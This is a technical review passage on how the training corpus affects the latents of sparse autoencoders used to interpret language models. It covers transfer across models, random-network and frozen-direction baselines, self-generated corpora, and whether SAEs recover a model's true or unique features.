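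An SAE seems to transfer better to a new model than to new text, which is surprising because it is meant to describe the model. This is partly because researchers have tested the two changes differently. Studies of model transfer mostly measure reconstruction, while the most striking differences between corpora are in individual latents. Either change worsens reconstruction only moderately, though new text worsened it more than a new model did in tests by Galichin and colleagues. Individual latents can behave quite differently after either change.

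New text still harms reconstruction more than switching to a fine-tuned model does, because new text changes how often concepts appear. If a concept is a thousand times as common in chat as in web text, as in the earlier illustration, an SAE without a latent for it has a thousand times as much average error from that concept on chat as on web text. Replacing a base model with its chat version on the same web text doesn't change how often the concept appears. As long as fine-tuning keeps most of the model's directions in place, the SAE's latents still cover most of the common concepts.

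The results from Mistral fit this account. The base and chat SAEs both reconstructed activations worse on about 50 instructions and the chat model's answers than on the Pile. The two still performed about as well as each other, so the text they were both trained on mattered more than which model's activations they learned from.

Similar directions can exist even in models of different sizes. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), Chen, Merullo and colleagues used a fitted linear map and a constant shift to transfer SAE weights from one language model to another. They found that the two models' representations were highly similar. The map is necessary because each model has its own coordinates.

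An SAE trained on one model can become unreliable when reused on a fine-tuned version of it. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* (ICML 2026) took an SAE trained on the original CLIP, a model that links images with text, and tested it on CLIP fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that makes compact changes to a model's weights. The SAE became unreliable as the images moved away from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Reconstruction worsened, classification with the SAE in place became less accurate, and latents became less specific to one class. Scores based only on a latent's top images could overestimate its quality, much as top sentences had misled people interpreting BERT.

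*Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024), an earlier CLIP study, reports a more encouraging result: an SAE trained on ImageNet also worked on shifted and more specialised image datasets. The study adapted CLIP by adding learned prompts, which leave the model's weights unchanged, and the latents' activities changed only slightly. The type of adaptation may therefore matter, as well as how much the new images differ from the original ones.

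Retraining the SAE on the LoRA-adapted model's activations recovered much of the lost quality. But the retrained SAE was trained on both new images and a new model's activations, so the gain could come from either. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, describes how to separate the two by fine-tuning copies of one SAE in two orders, with either the new data or the new model introduced first. The CLIP experiment lacks an SAE trained on the original model's activations for the new images. If that SAE did nearly as well on the adapted model as the fully retrained one, the images would account for most of the recovery.

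## Structure in the text versus structure in the model

Researchers train SAEs to learn about a model, but every activation comes from running the model on some text. Patterns in the text can carry over into the activations even if the model doesn't use them, and an SAE can then learn an easily labelled latent for one of these unused patterns. The French-recipe latent could be an example. If later layers use language and subject separately, the SAE learned the combination only because French and recipes happen to occur together in the corpus.

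Sparsity doesn't rule this out. Peng and colleagues justify assuming it on the grounds that a single sentence contains few concepts. That is a fact about text, and it doesn't establish how the model divides up its input.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, generalises this worry. It distinguishes features of the activations, which describe how a layer's activations are distributed, from features of the model, which are the units the model's own computations use. It argues, with four examples, that a method that examines one layer's activations in isolation, as an SAE does, will probably find features of the activations.

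In the simplest case, a model computes something from two numbers, x and y, without using any relation between them. If x and y always fall on a complicated curve in the data, the activations have a corresponding structure, and a researcher could mistake it for something the model has learned. The same model's activations would not have that structure if it were run on data where x and y are unrelated.

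A model may also divide a curve differently from the SAE. An SAE with 500 latents might use each for a short segment, much as Michaud and colleagues' SAEs divided a circle into arcs. The model's later layers might use only 100 directions, most of them coarser but a few much finer where detail matters. The activations alone don't show where detail matters. SAEs trained on the input to GPT-2 small's first layer learn segment-like latents, which correspond to a token's position in the passage.

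The third example has four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Later layers read colour and shape separately, but an SAE with four latents will learn one for each object, because that needs one active latent at a time instead of two. Sparsity doesn't always favour combinations, as Apollo Research points out in the comments on its essay. Suppose two large families of features each have three features active at once. A latent for every pair would mean nine active latents at a time, compared with six if each feature had its own latent. Apollo Research claims that an SAE tends toward the sparser description, which may not be the one the model uses.

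In the last example, ten neurons together approximate x², and the next layer uses only the weighted sum of them that gives the answer. The activations also vary in other directions, which are unused by-products of the computation, and nothing in an SAE's training favors the direction that the next layer uses. In a large model, thousands of such calculations could overlap in one layer. The unused directions would be active on related passages, so their latents could look almost meaningful.

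A footnote to *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* connects the argument to the choice of corpus. The model presumably has the same features whatever text researchers use to study it, yet SAE latents depend heavily on the text they are trained on.

### Testing latents by changing them

Several commenters replied that researchers can check whether the model uses a latent by changing its activity and watching the output. A latent for an unused pattern should have no effect. This is useful evidence, but a latent can affect the output even if it partly represents a pattern the model doesn't use. Suppose its decoder vector points midway between two perpendicular directions, one unused and one that later layers read. Adding one unit along the decoder vector adds 0.71 units along the direction those layers read, so the output changes even though half of the vector's squared length comes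 from the unused direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) showed that an intervention on a subspace can have exactly the intended effect on behaviour and still mislead researchers about how the model produces that behaviour.

Another commenter argued that an SAE that finds the right underlying features can be useful even if it breaks them down differently from the model. Apollo Research answered that the same is true of individual neurons, which contain all the information in an inconvenient form, and that the purpose of a decomposition is to find the form the model uses. The commenter replied that it would be valuable to know that a model represents red and square, even if the SAE reports "red square" as a unit, and that this is much harder to learn from neurons. Tracing the model's computations does require the form the model uses, but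 producing a readable list of what the activations contain may not.

The essay recommends methods that take in more of the model, such as transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, or methods that decompose the weights directly. These don't automatically solve the problem. If an MLP only rotates the plane containing the x–y curve, a transcoder will still find the curve on both sides of the MLP. The essay acknowledges this, and also that its argument is not conclusive, which is why its title says "may". Its examples don't show how many latents in a real SAE describe only the text. One way to investigate this is to keep the text and remove everything the model has learned.

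### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents per token on 100 million tokens of RedPajama, using five versions of each model. The versions differ partly in their embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before the first layer.

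| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Original | Original |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of each original matrix | Original |
| Randomised, embeddings included | Same | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Step 0 | As they were before training began | Same |
| Control | Original | New random vector every time a token occurs |

A language model wrote a description of each of 100 latents per SAE, then used the descriptions to judge whether the right tokens were marked in a set of passages. In Pythia 6.9B, the description scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The randomised versions' explained variance was also generally closer to the trained model's than to the control's. The randomised versions of the smallest models got relatively low description scores, which fits an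 earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who could tell trained from random one-layer models this way.

Token identity explains much of this, as the control shows. A random network still gives "record" the same embedding each time, so the word's identity survives in later activations. The control breaks the link between word and embedding, and the descriptions stop working. At layer 16 of the randomised model with its original embeddings, one latent was active on "record" in the phrases "record of publications", "record 1.2 million" (barrels) and "help record the history". Its description scored 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the same layer of the trained model, a latent active on numbers, mostly in European street addresses, scored 0.96. The scores are nearly equal, but only the address latent depends on much more than which token is present.

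Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens in its top passages, using entropy. It is zero if all the activity falls on one token and rises as more tokens share it. These are the values for two randomly sampled latents per layer in Pythia 6.9B:

| Layer | Trained | Randomised, embeddings kept | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01, 0.05 | 0.22, 0.11 | 0.56, 0.56 |
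| 4 | 0.10, 0.23 | 0.35, 0.07 | 0.57, 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.10, 0.06 | 0.12, 0.37 | 0.58, 0.48 |
| 12 | 0.44, 0.16 | 0.03, 0.03 | 0.52, 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.41, 0.54 | 0.00, 0.15 | 0.58, 0.55 |

Two latents per layer are weak evidence, but the full results also show entropy rising with depth in the trained model and not in the randomised ones. High entropy alone doesn't indicate quality, since the control has it too. Unlike the randomised models, the trained model has some latents that combine high entropy with an accurate description. In the randomised models, descriptions get worse as activity spreads over more tokens.

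Why would an SAE find anything orderly in a random network? Suppose the embeddings are already in superposition, so that x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The features are exactly as sparse as before, and only their directions have changed. An SAE can find them as easily as in the embeddings if the new directions remain distinct enough.

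Real layers also apply non-linear functions, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a random two-layer MLP. The data had 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. SAEs could represent the original data much more sparsely than random noise with the same mean and spread, but the difference was much smaller after the MLP. This suggests that random MLPs produce fairly sparse outputs whatever their input. Some latents could therefore reflect the network's architecture rather than the text or anything the model learned. The study did not determine which explanation matters more for language models.

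These results are strong evidence against treating a high average description score as proof that an SAE has found learned features. Even a tiny SAE for Pythia 1B, with four active latents and only twice as many latents as dimensions, scored about as well as the normal ones, though its reconstruction was clearly worse. We can conclude much less from the results about the latents of trained models, because similar averages can come from different latents. Heap and colleagues explicitly say they aren't claiming that SAEs miss what training adds. The paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title limits the claim to the metrics.

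Other measures do separate trained models from randomised ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that seed-stable latents largely disappeared when they gave GPT-2 random weights. A further test would be to run a trained and a randomised model on the same text and match their SAEs' latents by activations, since the two SAEs' decoder directions aren't comparable. If a latent from the trained model had a close match in the randomised one, learned computation wouldn't be needed to explain when it is active.

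### Latents for common words and phrases

Latents like the one for "record" are common in SAEs for trained models too. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) studied a public SAE suite for GPT-2 small and estimated that 35% to 45% of latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70% do so for common pairs of tokens. To find such latents, they gave the model each token alone after the start-of-text marker and recorded which latents activated. At layer 8, 76% of the latents activated on at least one of these single tokens. The first 21 latents included ones for "told", "With", "Pier" and "recipe" or "recipes".

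Their explanation is close to the allocation argument. The current token accounts for much of an activation, even in later layers, and some short phrases are more than a million times as common as others in OpenWebText. An SAE can therefore greatly lower its average error by memorising the common phrases, and SAEs do reconstruct these better and with fewer latents than rare ones. A corpus of code or medical records would have different common phrases, so text statistics can directly determine the dictionary.

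Dooms and Wilhelm propose to store this information outside the dictionary. For each token t, a lookup table adds a fixed vector to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} + W_{lookup}(t)$$

The latents then only need to represent what the context adds. At the same reconstruction error, these SAEs used about 25% fewer active latents, and they reached the ordinary SAE's final error 6 to 10 times faster in training. Under 5% of their latents responded to any single token. In a blind comparison of 20 latents per SAE, the average complexity of TopK latents rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a scale where 1 means a single token and 5 means deep meaning. Dooms and Wilhelm call this result preliminary because the sample is small.

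Even so, a latent for "told" may well match something the model uses, because the model has to represent the current word to predict the next one. But the latent reveals little about what the model does with the word. Dooms and Wilhelm suspect that such latents reflect token statistics more than interesting behaviour, but they test what activates a latent, not whether later layers use it.

### Random directions in place of learned ones

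Heap and colleagues randomised the model, whereas Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE. They argue that if the usual tests measure how well an SAE has learned the model's features, an SAE whose directions are frozen at random values should score very poorly.

They used three baselines. One fixes the decoder vectors at random values and trains only the rest. Another does the same with the encoder vectors. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder vector can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. They trained all of them on 500 million tokens of OpenWebText. The table gives average scores for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

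| SAE | Explained variance | Accuracy of a classifier using one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 72% | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 66% | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 69% | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 64% | 0.64 |

The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts stay the same. In a separate test, a language model's descriptions of the latents predicted where they would be active, with 90% accuracy for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

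Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every measure. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, which is the frozen decoder for classification and the soft-frozen decoder for the others. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, full training gave significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, higher classification accuracy in 21 and better editing in 20, though the advantage was often small.

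The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than its name suggests. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start, and in 2,304 dimensions almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen vector has practically no chance of reaching an arbitrary feature's exact direction, but it can turn partway toward any feature. Still, when they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which lowers the maximum cosine with a perpendicular direction to 0.31, classification accuracy fell only from 66% to 64% and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

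Freezing the decoder still lets the encoder learn, so a latent can detect a real concept while its decoder vector points in an arbitrary direction. Descriptions and classifiers can't reveal this because they use only the latent's activity. Freezing the encoder is a harder test of detection, and the results were worse. Only about 30% of the latents had descriptions with over 70% accuracy.

The editing scores average success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, the test is almost uninformative, because every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including one that explained none of the variance.

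The same paper tested SAEs on data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. When the features' frequencies varied widely, as they do in text, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs found only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. TopK found 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% and the other three found almost none, so some of the failure comes from how those three designs train. TopK had no such advantage on Gemma, where its frozen versions again came close to the fully trained one.

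Like Heap and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, not of SAEs themselves. An SAE can score well on these tests whether its latents follow the model's features or do little more than sort the text.

### Text from the model itself

If outside text introduces patterns foreign to the model, the model can write the corpus instead. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho and colleagues gave each model only the start-of-text marker and let it continue, collecting about 100 million tokens in most cases. They expected outside text to produce less stable latents and more of what they call fake features if it went beyond what the model had learned.

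A latent counted as a fake feature if it was active on more than 10% of the tokens in randomly generated sequences. In five of seven models, SAEs trained on text the model had generated had a smaller share of fake features than SAEs trained on web corpora. The two exceptions were Pythia models, perhaps because their pretraining data, the Pile, was also one of the web corpora in the comparison.

This definition is a poor test of whether a latent reflects the text rather than the model. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) found that latents active on a large share of tokens often have a real function, such as tracking position. Random sequences have positions too, so a position latent could be active on them and count as fake. A latent for French recipes would probably stay inactive on random tokens and pass, even if it reflected only a coincidence in the corpus.

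In the earlier seed comparison, SAEs for Pythia agreed at least as well on the model's own text as on instruction data. That fits what Cho and colleagues expected, but another of their results makes the explanation less certain. Pythia 2.8B and Pythia 1.4B were both trained on the Pile, yet when the 2.8B model's SAEs were trained on text from the 1.4B model, the overlap fell from 29% to 23%, about the level seen with the better instruction datasets.

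Against web text, the method failed to improve stability:

| Model | The Pile | FineWeb | Model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 54.1% | 52.1% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57.8% | 57.9% | 55.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.9% | 42.3% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.2% | 22.5% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% | 9.4% | 9.1% |

The Pile gave a higher overlap than generated text in all five models, and FineWeb did in four. Many of the gaps are small, and each figure comes from only two seeds. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text did better because it is already familiar to these models and more varied than the text they generated. In Gemma's generated texts, for example, only 0.4% of the vocabulary, about 1,000 tokens, ever appeared first. Many tokens are word fragments that would rarely start a document, but the figure for GPT-2 was 21%.

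A better argument for self-generated text than stability is that using it should remove patterns in human text that the model has failed to learn. In Apollo Research's first example, the model ignores the relation between x and y. If the model generated x and y itself, it couldn't reproduce a relation that its computations don't contain, so the curve would disappear from the data. Using self-generated text wouldn't remove the by-products of computation or stop an SAE from merging colour and shape. Coincidences that the model has learned would also remain. If most recipes in its pretraining data were French, most of the recipes it writes might be too.

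A model's own output is not a neutral corpus either. Its concept frequencies reflect how often the model writes about each concept rather than how often people do, and a model can represent concepts it seldom writes about. Claude 3 Sonnet could name London's boroughs when asked, but might rarely mention most of them unprompted. A chat model refuses in response to user requests, so text generated from only a start marker could contain very few refusals. Cho and colleagues suggest making the first token more varied or raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. Either change would produce a different corpus from the same model, and the researcher would still have to choose between them.

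## Does corpus dependence refute the claim to find a model's true features?

The claim that an SAE finds a model's true features combines three claims. Completeness means that the SAE has a latent for every feature. Uniqueness means that only one list of features is correct, ignoring order, and that the SAE finds it. Use means that the model computes with the units on the list. One of these claims can be true without another. For example, an SAE that found half of the features a model uses, and nothing else, would satisfy use but not completeness.

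Corpus dependence refutes completeness for SAEs of the sizes people have trained. It casts serious doubt on uniqueness but has almost no bearing on use.

### The argument, premise by premise

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call corpus dependence undesirable in a method that researchers had hoped would find the fundamental units of a network's computation. The argument behind that remark runs roughly as follows:

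- A model with fixed weights has one fixed set of features.
- An SAE that found the complete and unique list would return that set, whatever its training corpus.
- SAEs trained on different corpora return different lists.
- So at most one of those SAEs has found the complete and unique list.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Since no corpus stands out as the right one, there is little reason to think that any of the SAEs has found the list of the model's true features.

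For small models, there is good evidence that SAEs trained on different corpora learn different lists of features. On GPT-2 small, SAEs trained on different corpora shared fewer latents than SAEs trained with different seeds. On Qwen, the SAE trained on chat data had a much better refusal latent than the one trained on the Pile. On larger models, SAEs trained with different seeds already differ so much that nobody can yet tell how much the corpus adds.

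Results from a single corpus already show that an SAE can miss some of a model's features. Claude 3 Sonnet's largest SAE had no latents for many of the London boroughs that the model could list. Comparing SAEs trained on different corpora shows that the gaps can include something as important as refusal.

Whether uniqueness fails depends on how the lists differ. If one SAE has latents for French and cooking and another has latents for French and law, both could be parts of the same list. If one has latents for French and cooking and the other has latents for French and French recipes, they describe the same tokens differently, and at least one of them doesn't match the model's own units.

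SAEs trained with different seeds also learn different features, but they all minimise the same loss, so someone who believes a model has one true set of features can blame imperfect training. Changing the corpus changes the loss itself, so SAEs trained on different corpora could differ even if both were trained perfectly.

A latent can be useful even if an SAE trained on another corpus doesn't learn it. If removing the chat SAE's refusal latent stops a model from refusing, it does so no matter what the Pile SAE learned.

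### One list, seen in parts

The best reply concedes that an SAE may not find all of a model's features, but maintains that there is one fixed list of them. On this view, each SAE finds the features on the list that are common enough in its corpus. The idea goes back to 2023, when Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE with no limit on its size would return an idealised set of features. A smaller SAE covers roughly the same range with less specific features.

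For example, an SAE with 512 latents trained on their one-layer model had a single latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. An SAE with 4,096 latents had three: one mainly for the letters, one mainly for the digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. The researchers had not expected the model to distinguish those strings from other base64.

Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features, but they thought agreement between models suggested that features exist in some sense beyond a single model. They compared SAEs for two one-layer models trained with different seeds. The median correlation between the activity of a latent and its closest counterpart in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Both models learned from the same kind of text, though, so some of the agreement could come from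 the text.

The conjecture concerns width, but it extends naturally to corpora, where it makes predictions that researchers can test:

- A latent from a narrow corpus should reappear in a wide enough SAE trained on a broad corpus that includes the same kind of text.
- If the broad SAE is too small for that, it should have a coarser latent covering the same ground.
- The overlap between SAEs from different corpora should rise as they get wider.

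The evidence best fits the prediction about coarser latents. The Pile SAE had a latent for references to harm, where the chat SAE had one for the end of a harmful request. Claude's general SAE had latents for dangerous items, and more specific ones appeared after Anthropic added text about biological weapons.

The other two predictions lack a direct test. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* mentions that very wide SAEs trained on diverse text might cover many kinds of text at once, but leaves this to future work. The closest evidence on width is discouraging, because the share of latents that match across seeds falls as SAEs get wider.

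Absorption is harder to reconcile with a single list of true features. In the toy experiment with four features, co-occurrence alone turned one latent into a mixture of two features. The SAE had enough latents for all four, so the mixture wasn't due to a lack of room for the full list. A defender could add the mixture to the list as another feature, but then the list would need an entry for every pair of features that always occur together in some corpus, and a thousand features have 499,500 possible pairs.

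The idea of unlimited width also runs into trouble with the loss that ReLU SAEs minimise. Their decoder vectors have length 1, so for any exact reconstruction of an activation x, the triangle inequality gives

$$\sum_i f_i \;\ge\; \Big\|\sum_i f_i\,d_i\Big\| = \|x\|$$

The total activity, and therefore the penalty, is lowest when every active latent points along x. If width were unlimited and the encoder could tell directions apart, the ideal dictionary would have a separate latent for every direction in which an activation points. Sharkey and colleagues similarly argue that, in the limit, a larger and sparser dictionary gives each data point its own latent. Such a dictionary is a catalogue of the corpus. Bricken and colleagues presumably meant a dictionary whose latents stop splitting before that point, but nothing in the loss would make them stop.

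Another way to defend a single list is to keep only the latents that recur across many SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from the latents that reappeared most often across seeds. It was broadly competitive with ordinary TopK SAEs on standard tests, and pooling as few as four SAEs was enough to pick out mostly reproducible latents. Pooling SAEs trained on different corpora might produce an equally stable list, but the list would be less complete because it would tend to drop latents that only one corpus reveals, including the chat SAE's refusal latent.

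### Stitching and meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues make the opposing case in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that its members don't break down into smaller units. They argue that small SAEs are incomplete and that large ones aren't atomic.

To test for completeness, they added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. They applied it to eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Latents that improve the smaller SAE are "novel". Those that overlap with the smaller SAE's latents are "reconstruction" latents, and can replace their counterparts. Based on decoder cosine similarity, they classed 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE as novel relative to the smallest.

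One novel latent was active on "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smallest SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher on tokens where this latent was active than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher. Leask and colleagues turned the 768-latent SAE step by step into one with 12,288 latents by adding novel latents and then swapping groups of related ones. Both kinds of step improved reconstruction on average.

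A defender of the idealised list can accept all of this, because the conjecture already implies that small SAEs miss features. The results on atomicity are a bigger problem. Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both a blue latent and a square one. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder vectors. It used 2,304 meta-latents to describe 49,152 decoder vectors from a GPT-2 SAE, with about four meta-latents for each vector.

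The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for rugby included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. Given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

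The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. That is far more than chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain less than a tenth of a random vector in 768 dimensions. But tight clusters of latents could produce the same figure even if no latent combined several meta-latents. If each latent had a cosine of 0.74 with the centre of its cluster, one meta-latent per cluster would explain 55%. Bricken and colleagues' picture of true features in tight clusters predicts something like this. The Einstein and rugby examples favour combination, but the percentage alone doesn't distinguish it from clustering.

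Breaking a latent into parts also doesn't prove that the model uses the parts. Later layers might use the Einstein direction as a whole, for instance to predict "relativity". Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend choosing an SAE's width to suit the task. Their study covers two models and no very large SAEs.

All their GPT-2 SAEs were trained on OpenWebText, so the experiments compare SAEs of different widths but not SAEs trained on different corpora. Stitching would work just as well between a web-text SAE and a chat SAE for the same model. If adding the chat latents that have no close match improved the web SAE's reconstruction of chats, the two lists of features would be complementary, which the defence of a single list requires. If those latents helped only when they replaced existing web latents, the two SAEs would be dividing up the same information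 differently.

### When two autoencoders have to agree

If the data and the training objective allow only one answer, then two well-trained SAEs with enough data must agree. Ghosh and colleagues make this precise in a theorem about SAEs trained on a full stream of activations and on a random fraction of it. They make four assumptions:

- Both SAEs have the same objective: the same architecture, preprocessing, sparsity mechanism and loss, and the same weighting of different kinds of activation.
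- As the data grow, the average loss on each sample approaches the average loss on the whole population of activations.
- Training gets ever closer to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
- The features are identifiable. Every SAE with the lowest population loss has the same encoder and decoder directions, apart from order, and any SAE with clearly different directions has a clearly higher loss.

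Under these assumptions, the distance between the two SAEs' directions, after the best one-to-one matching, shrinks to zero. The proof is short. Let R be the population loss and R* its lowest value. Let a be the largest gap between an SAE's loss on the sample and its population loss, and let η be the amount by which training misses the lowest loss on the sample. Going from the population to the sample costs at most a, and so does going back, so a trained SAE satisfies

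$$R(\hat\theta) \le R^* + 2a + \eta$$

Suppose any SAE whose directions clearly differ from the best ones has a population loss at least 0.01 above R*. Once a falls to 0.003 and η to 0.002, the trained SAE's population loss is within 0.008 of R*, so its directions must be close to the best ones. The same holds for the other SAE, so the two SAEs' directions are close to each other.

The assumption of a common objective fails when the corpora differ. One SAE now minimises its average loss over web text and the other over chats. More data can bring each SAE closer to its own optimum, but the two optima may differ, and more data won't change that. In the earlier example of an SAE with two latents available, a French-recipe latent became better than a cookery latent once French recipes outnumbered other recipes by about eight to one. If the ratio is five to one in one corpus and twelve to one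 in another, two perfectly trained SAEs will learn different latents from the same model.

The same documents can give different objectives, depending on how activations are sampled from them. Farthest-point sampling gives unusual activations more weight, so the theorem covers the random samples that Ghosh and colleagues used but not their farthest-point samples.

Agreement across corpora is guaranteed only under the further assumption that the model's true dictionary has the lowest loss on every corpus. The toy experiments on absorption and on too few active latents contradict that assumption, because the SAE's loss was lower with a wrong dictionary than with the true one.

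The theorem also helps to interpret differences between seeds. SAEs trained on the same corpus with different seeds share an objective, so if they still learn different features after very long training on plenty of data, either training isn't reaching the lowest loss or the features aren't identifiable. Ghosh and colleagues assume identifiability but don't prove it for real SAEs.

Proofs of identifiability place conditions on the data as well as on the model. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) writes the data as X = HV, where each row of V is a feature's direction and each row of H gives the strength of every feature in one example. Recovering the features means finding a matrix A for which AH is close to the identity matrix, since then

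$$AX = (AH)\,V \approx V$$

This requires at least as many examples as features. It fails if a feature never appears in the corpus, because that feature's column in H is then all zeros. It also fails if two features always appear together in the same proportion, because their columns are then multiples of each other. Whether features are identifiable therefore depends on both the model and the corpus.

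Other conditions seem unlikely to hold in language models. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery when features are so sparse that almost every activation contains only one. The proof also requires that no two feature directions have a positive dot product, and a d-dimensional space can contain at most 2d such directions. GPT-2 small would therefore have at most 1,536 features, which is fewer than the number of latents in many SAEs trained on it.

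*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that recovering the latents' activities from noisy data requires conditions such as decoder vectors that point in clearly different directions. A French latent and a French-recipe latent with a cosine of 0.71 would suggest that this condition isn't met. The paper also says it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries that meet such conditions, and argues that the usual encoder is too simple to find the solutions that existing theory covers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still treats identifiability as an open concern.

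### Features relative to a distribution

The premise that fixed weights imply a fixed set of features is also questionable. A model may have features only relative to a distribution of inputs. Its weights define a function, and features are a good way to break down what that function does on certain inputs. Lewicki's filters are a precedent, since animal calls and snapping twigs had different efficient codes and neither was the true code for sound. On this view, a web SAE and a chat SAE can both be right, because they describe the model's behaviour on different inputs.

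This view is partly right but goes too far. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a neuron that makes a translation model choose masculine words, and data in which every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. The neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and nothing in the data can distinguish the two, though a sentence about a female doctor can. The model's weights already determine how the neuron would respond to that sentence, so the ambiguity is in the researcher's evidence and not in the model.

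Testing on more inputs still leaves some choices to make. A model also responds to garbled text and to prompts written to confuse it, and someone has to decide whether a feature's definition should cover those responses. There may also be no complete list of features for any distribution of inputs. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that a large enough list fully describes a model only if the model represents everything as combinations of directions and each direction has a single meaning. Even if both conditions hold, many of the directions might not correspond to concepts that people find meaningful.

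If features are relative to a distribution, researchers have to choose one. There are three obvious candidates:

| Reference text | Question it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | What did the model learn to represent? | Often unpublished, and short of the conversations a chat model has |
| Text the model generates | What does the model represent when it writes on its own? | Omits things the model knows but rarely mentions |
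| Deployment text | What happens when people use the model? | Private, changes over time, and may contain few of the rare cases that matter most |

Cho and colleagues use text generated by the model itself, partly as a substitute for pretraining data that developers don't publish. For Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs trained on this generated text did less damage to the model's predictions across five test corpora than SAEs trained on FineWeb. SAEs trained on the Pile did about as well as those trained on generated text, so this test doesn't show that the model's own output is the only right reference. The study didn't include instruction-tuned or reasoning models, for which the choice of reference matters most.

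Deployment text, with extra examples of the rare behaviour under investigation, is the natural starting point for a safety audit. Pretraining text is better for supporting claims about what a model learned in pretraining. "The model has this feature" is shorthand for a claim about the model on a certain kind of text, and researchers should name that text.

### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues, in a position paper at ICML 2026, avoid the question of true features by asking what SAEs are good for. They distinguish acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. When researchers want to detect mentions of dogs or make a model more flattering, they name the concept in advance, and simpler methods usually work better than SAEs. For detection, one reason is that an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the activation it came from.

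SAEs have an advantage when the researcher can't name the concept beforehand, such as when looking for properties of a headline that predict how many people click on it. An SAE supplies a long list of candidate properties, and the researcher can test the promising ones with other data. A candidate can be useful even if it isn't one of the model's basic units and doesn't appear in every SAE.

In this kind of work, corpus dependence can be an advantage. Someone studying Congress, for example, wants a list of latents that reflects what its members talk about. In examples collected by Peng and colleagues, an SAE trained on congressional speeches has latents for postal reform and criticism of inaction by Congress, while one trained on headlines has latents for economic inequality and "how to" questions.

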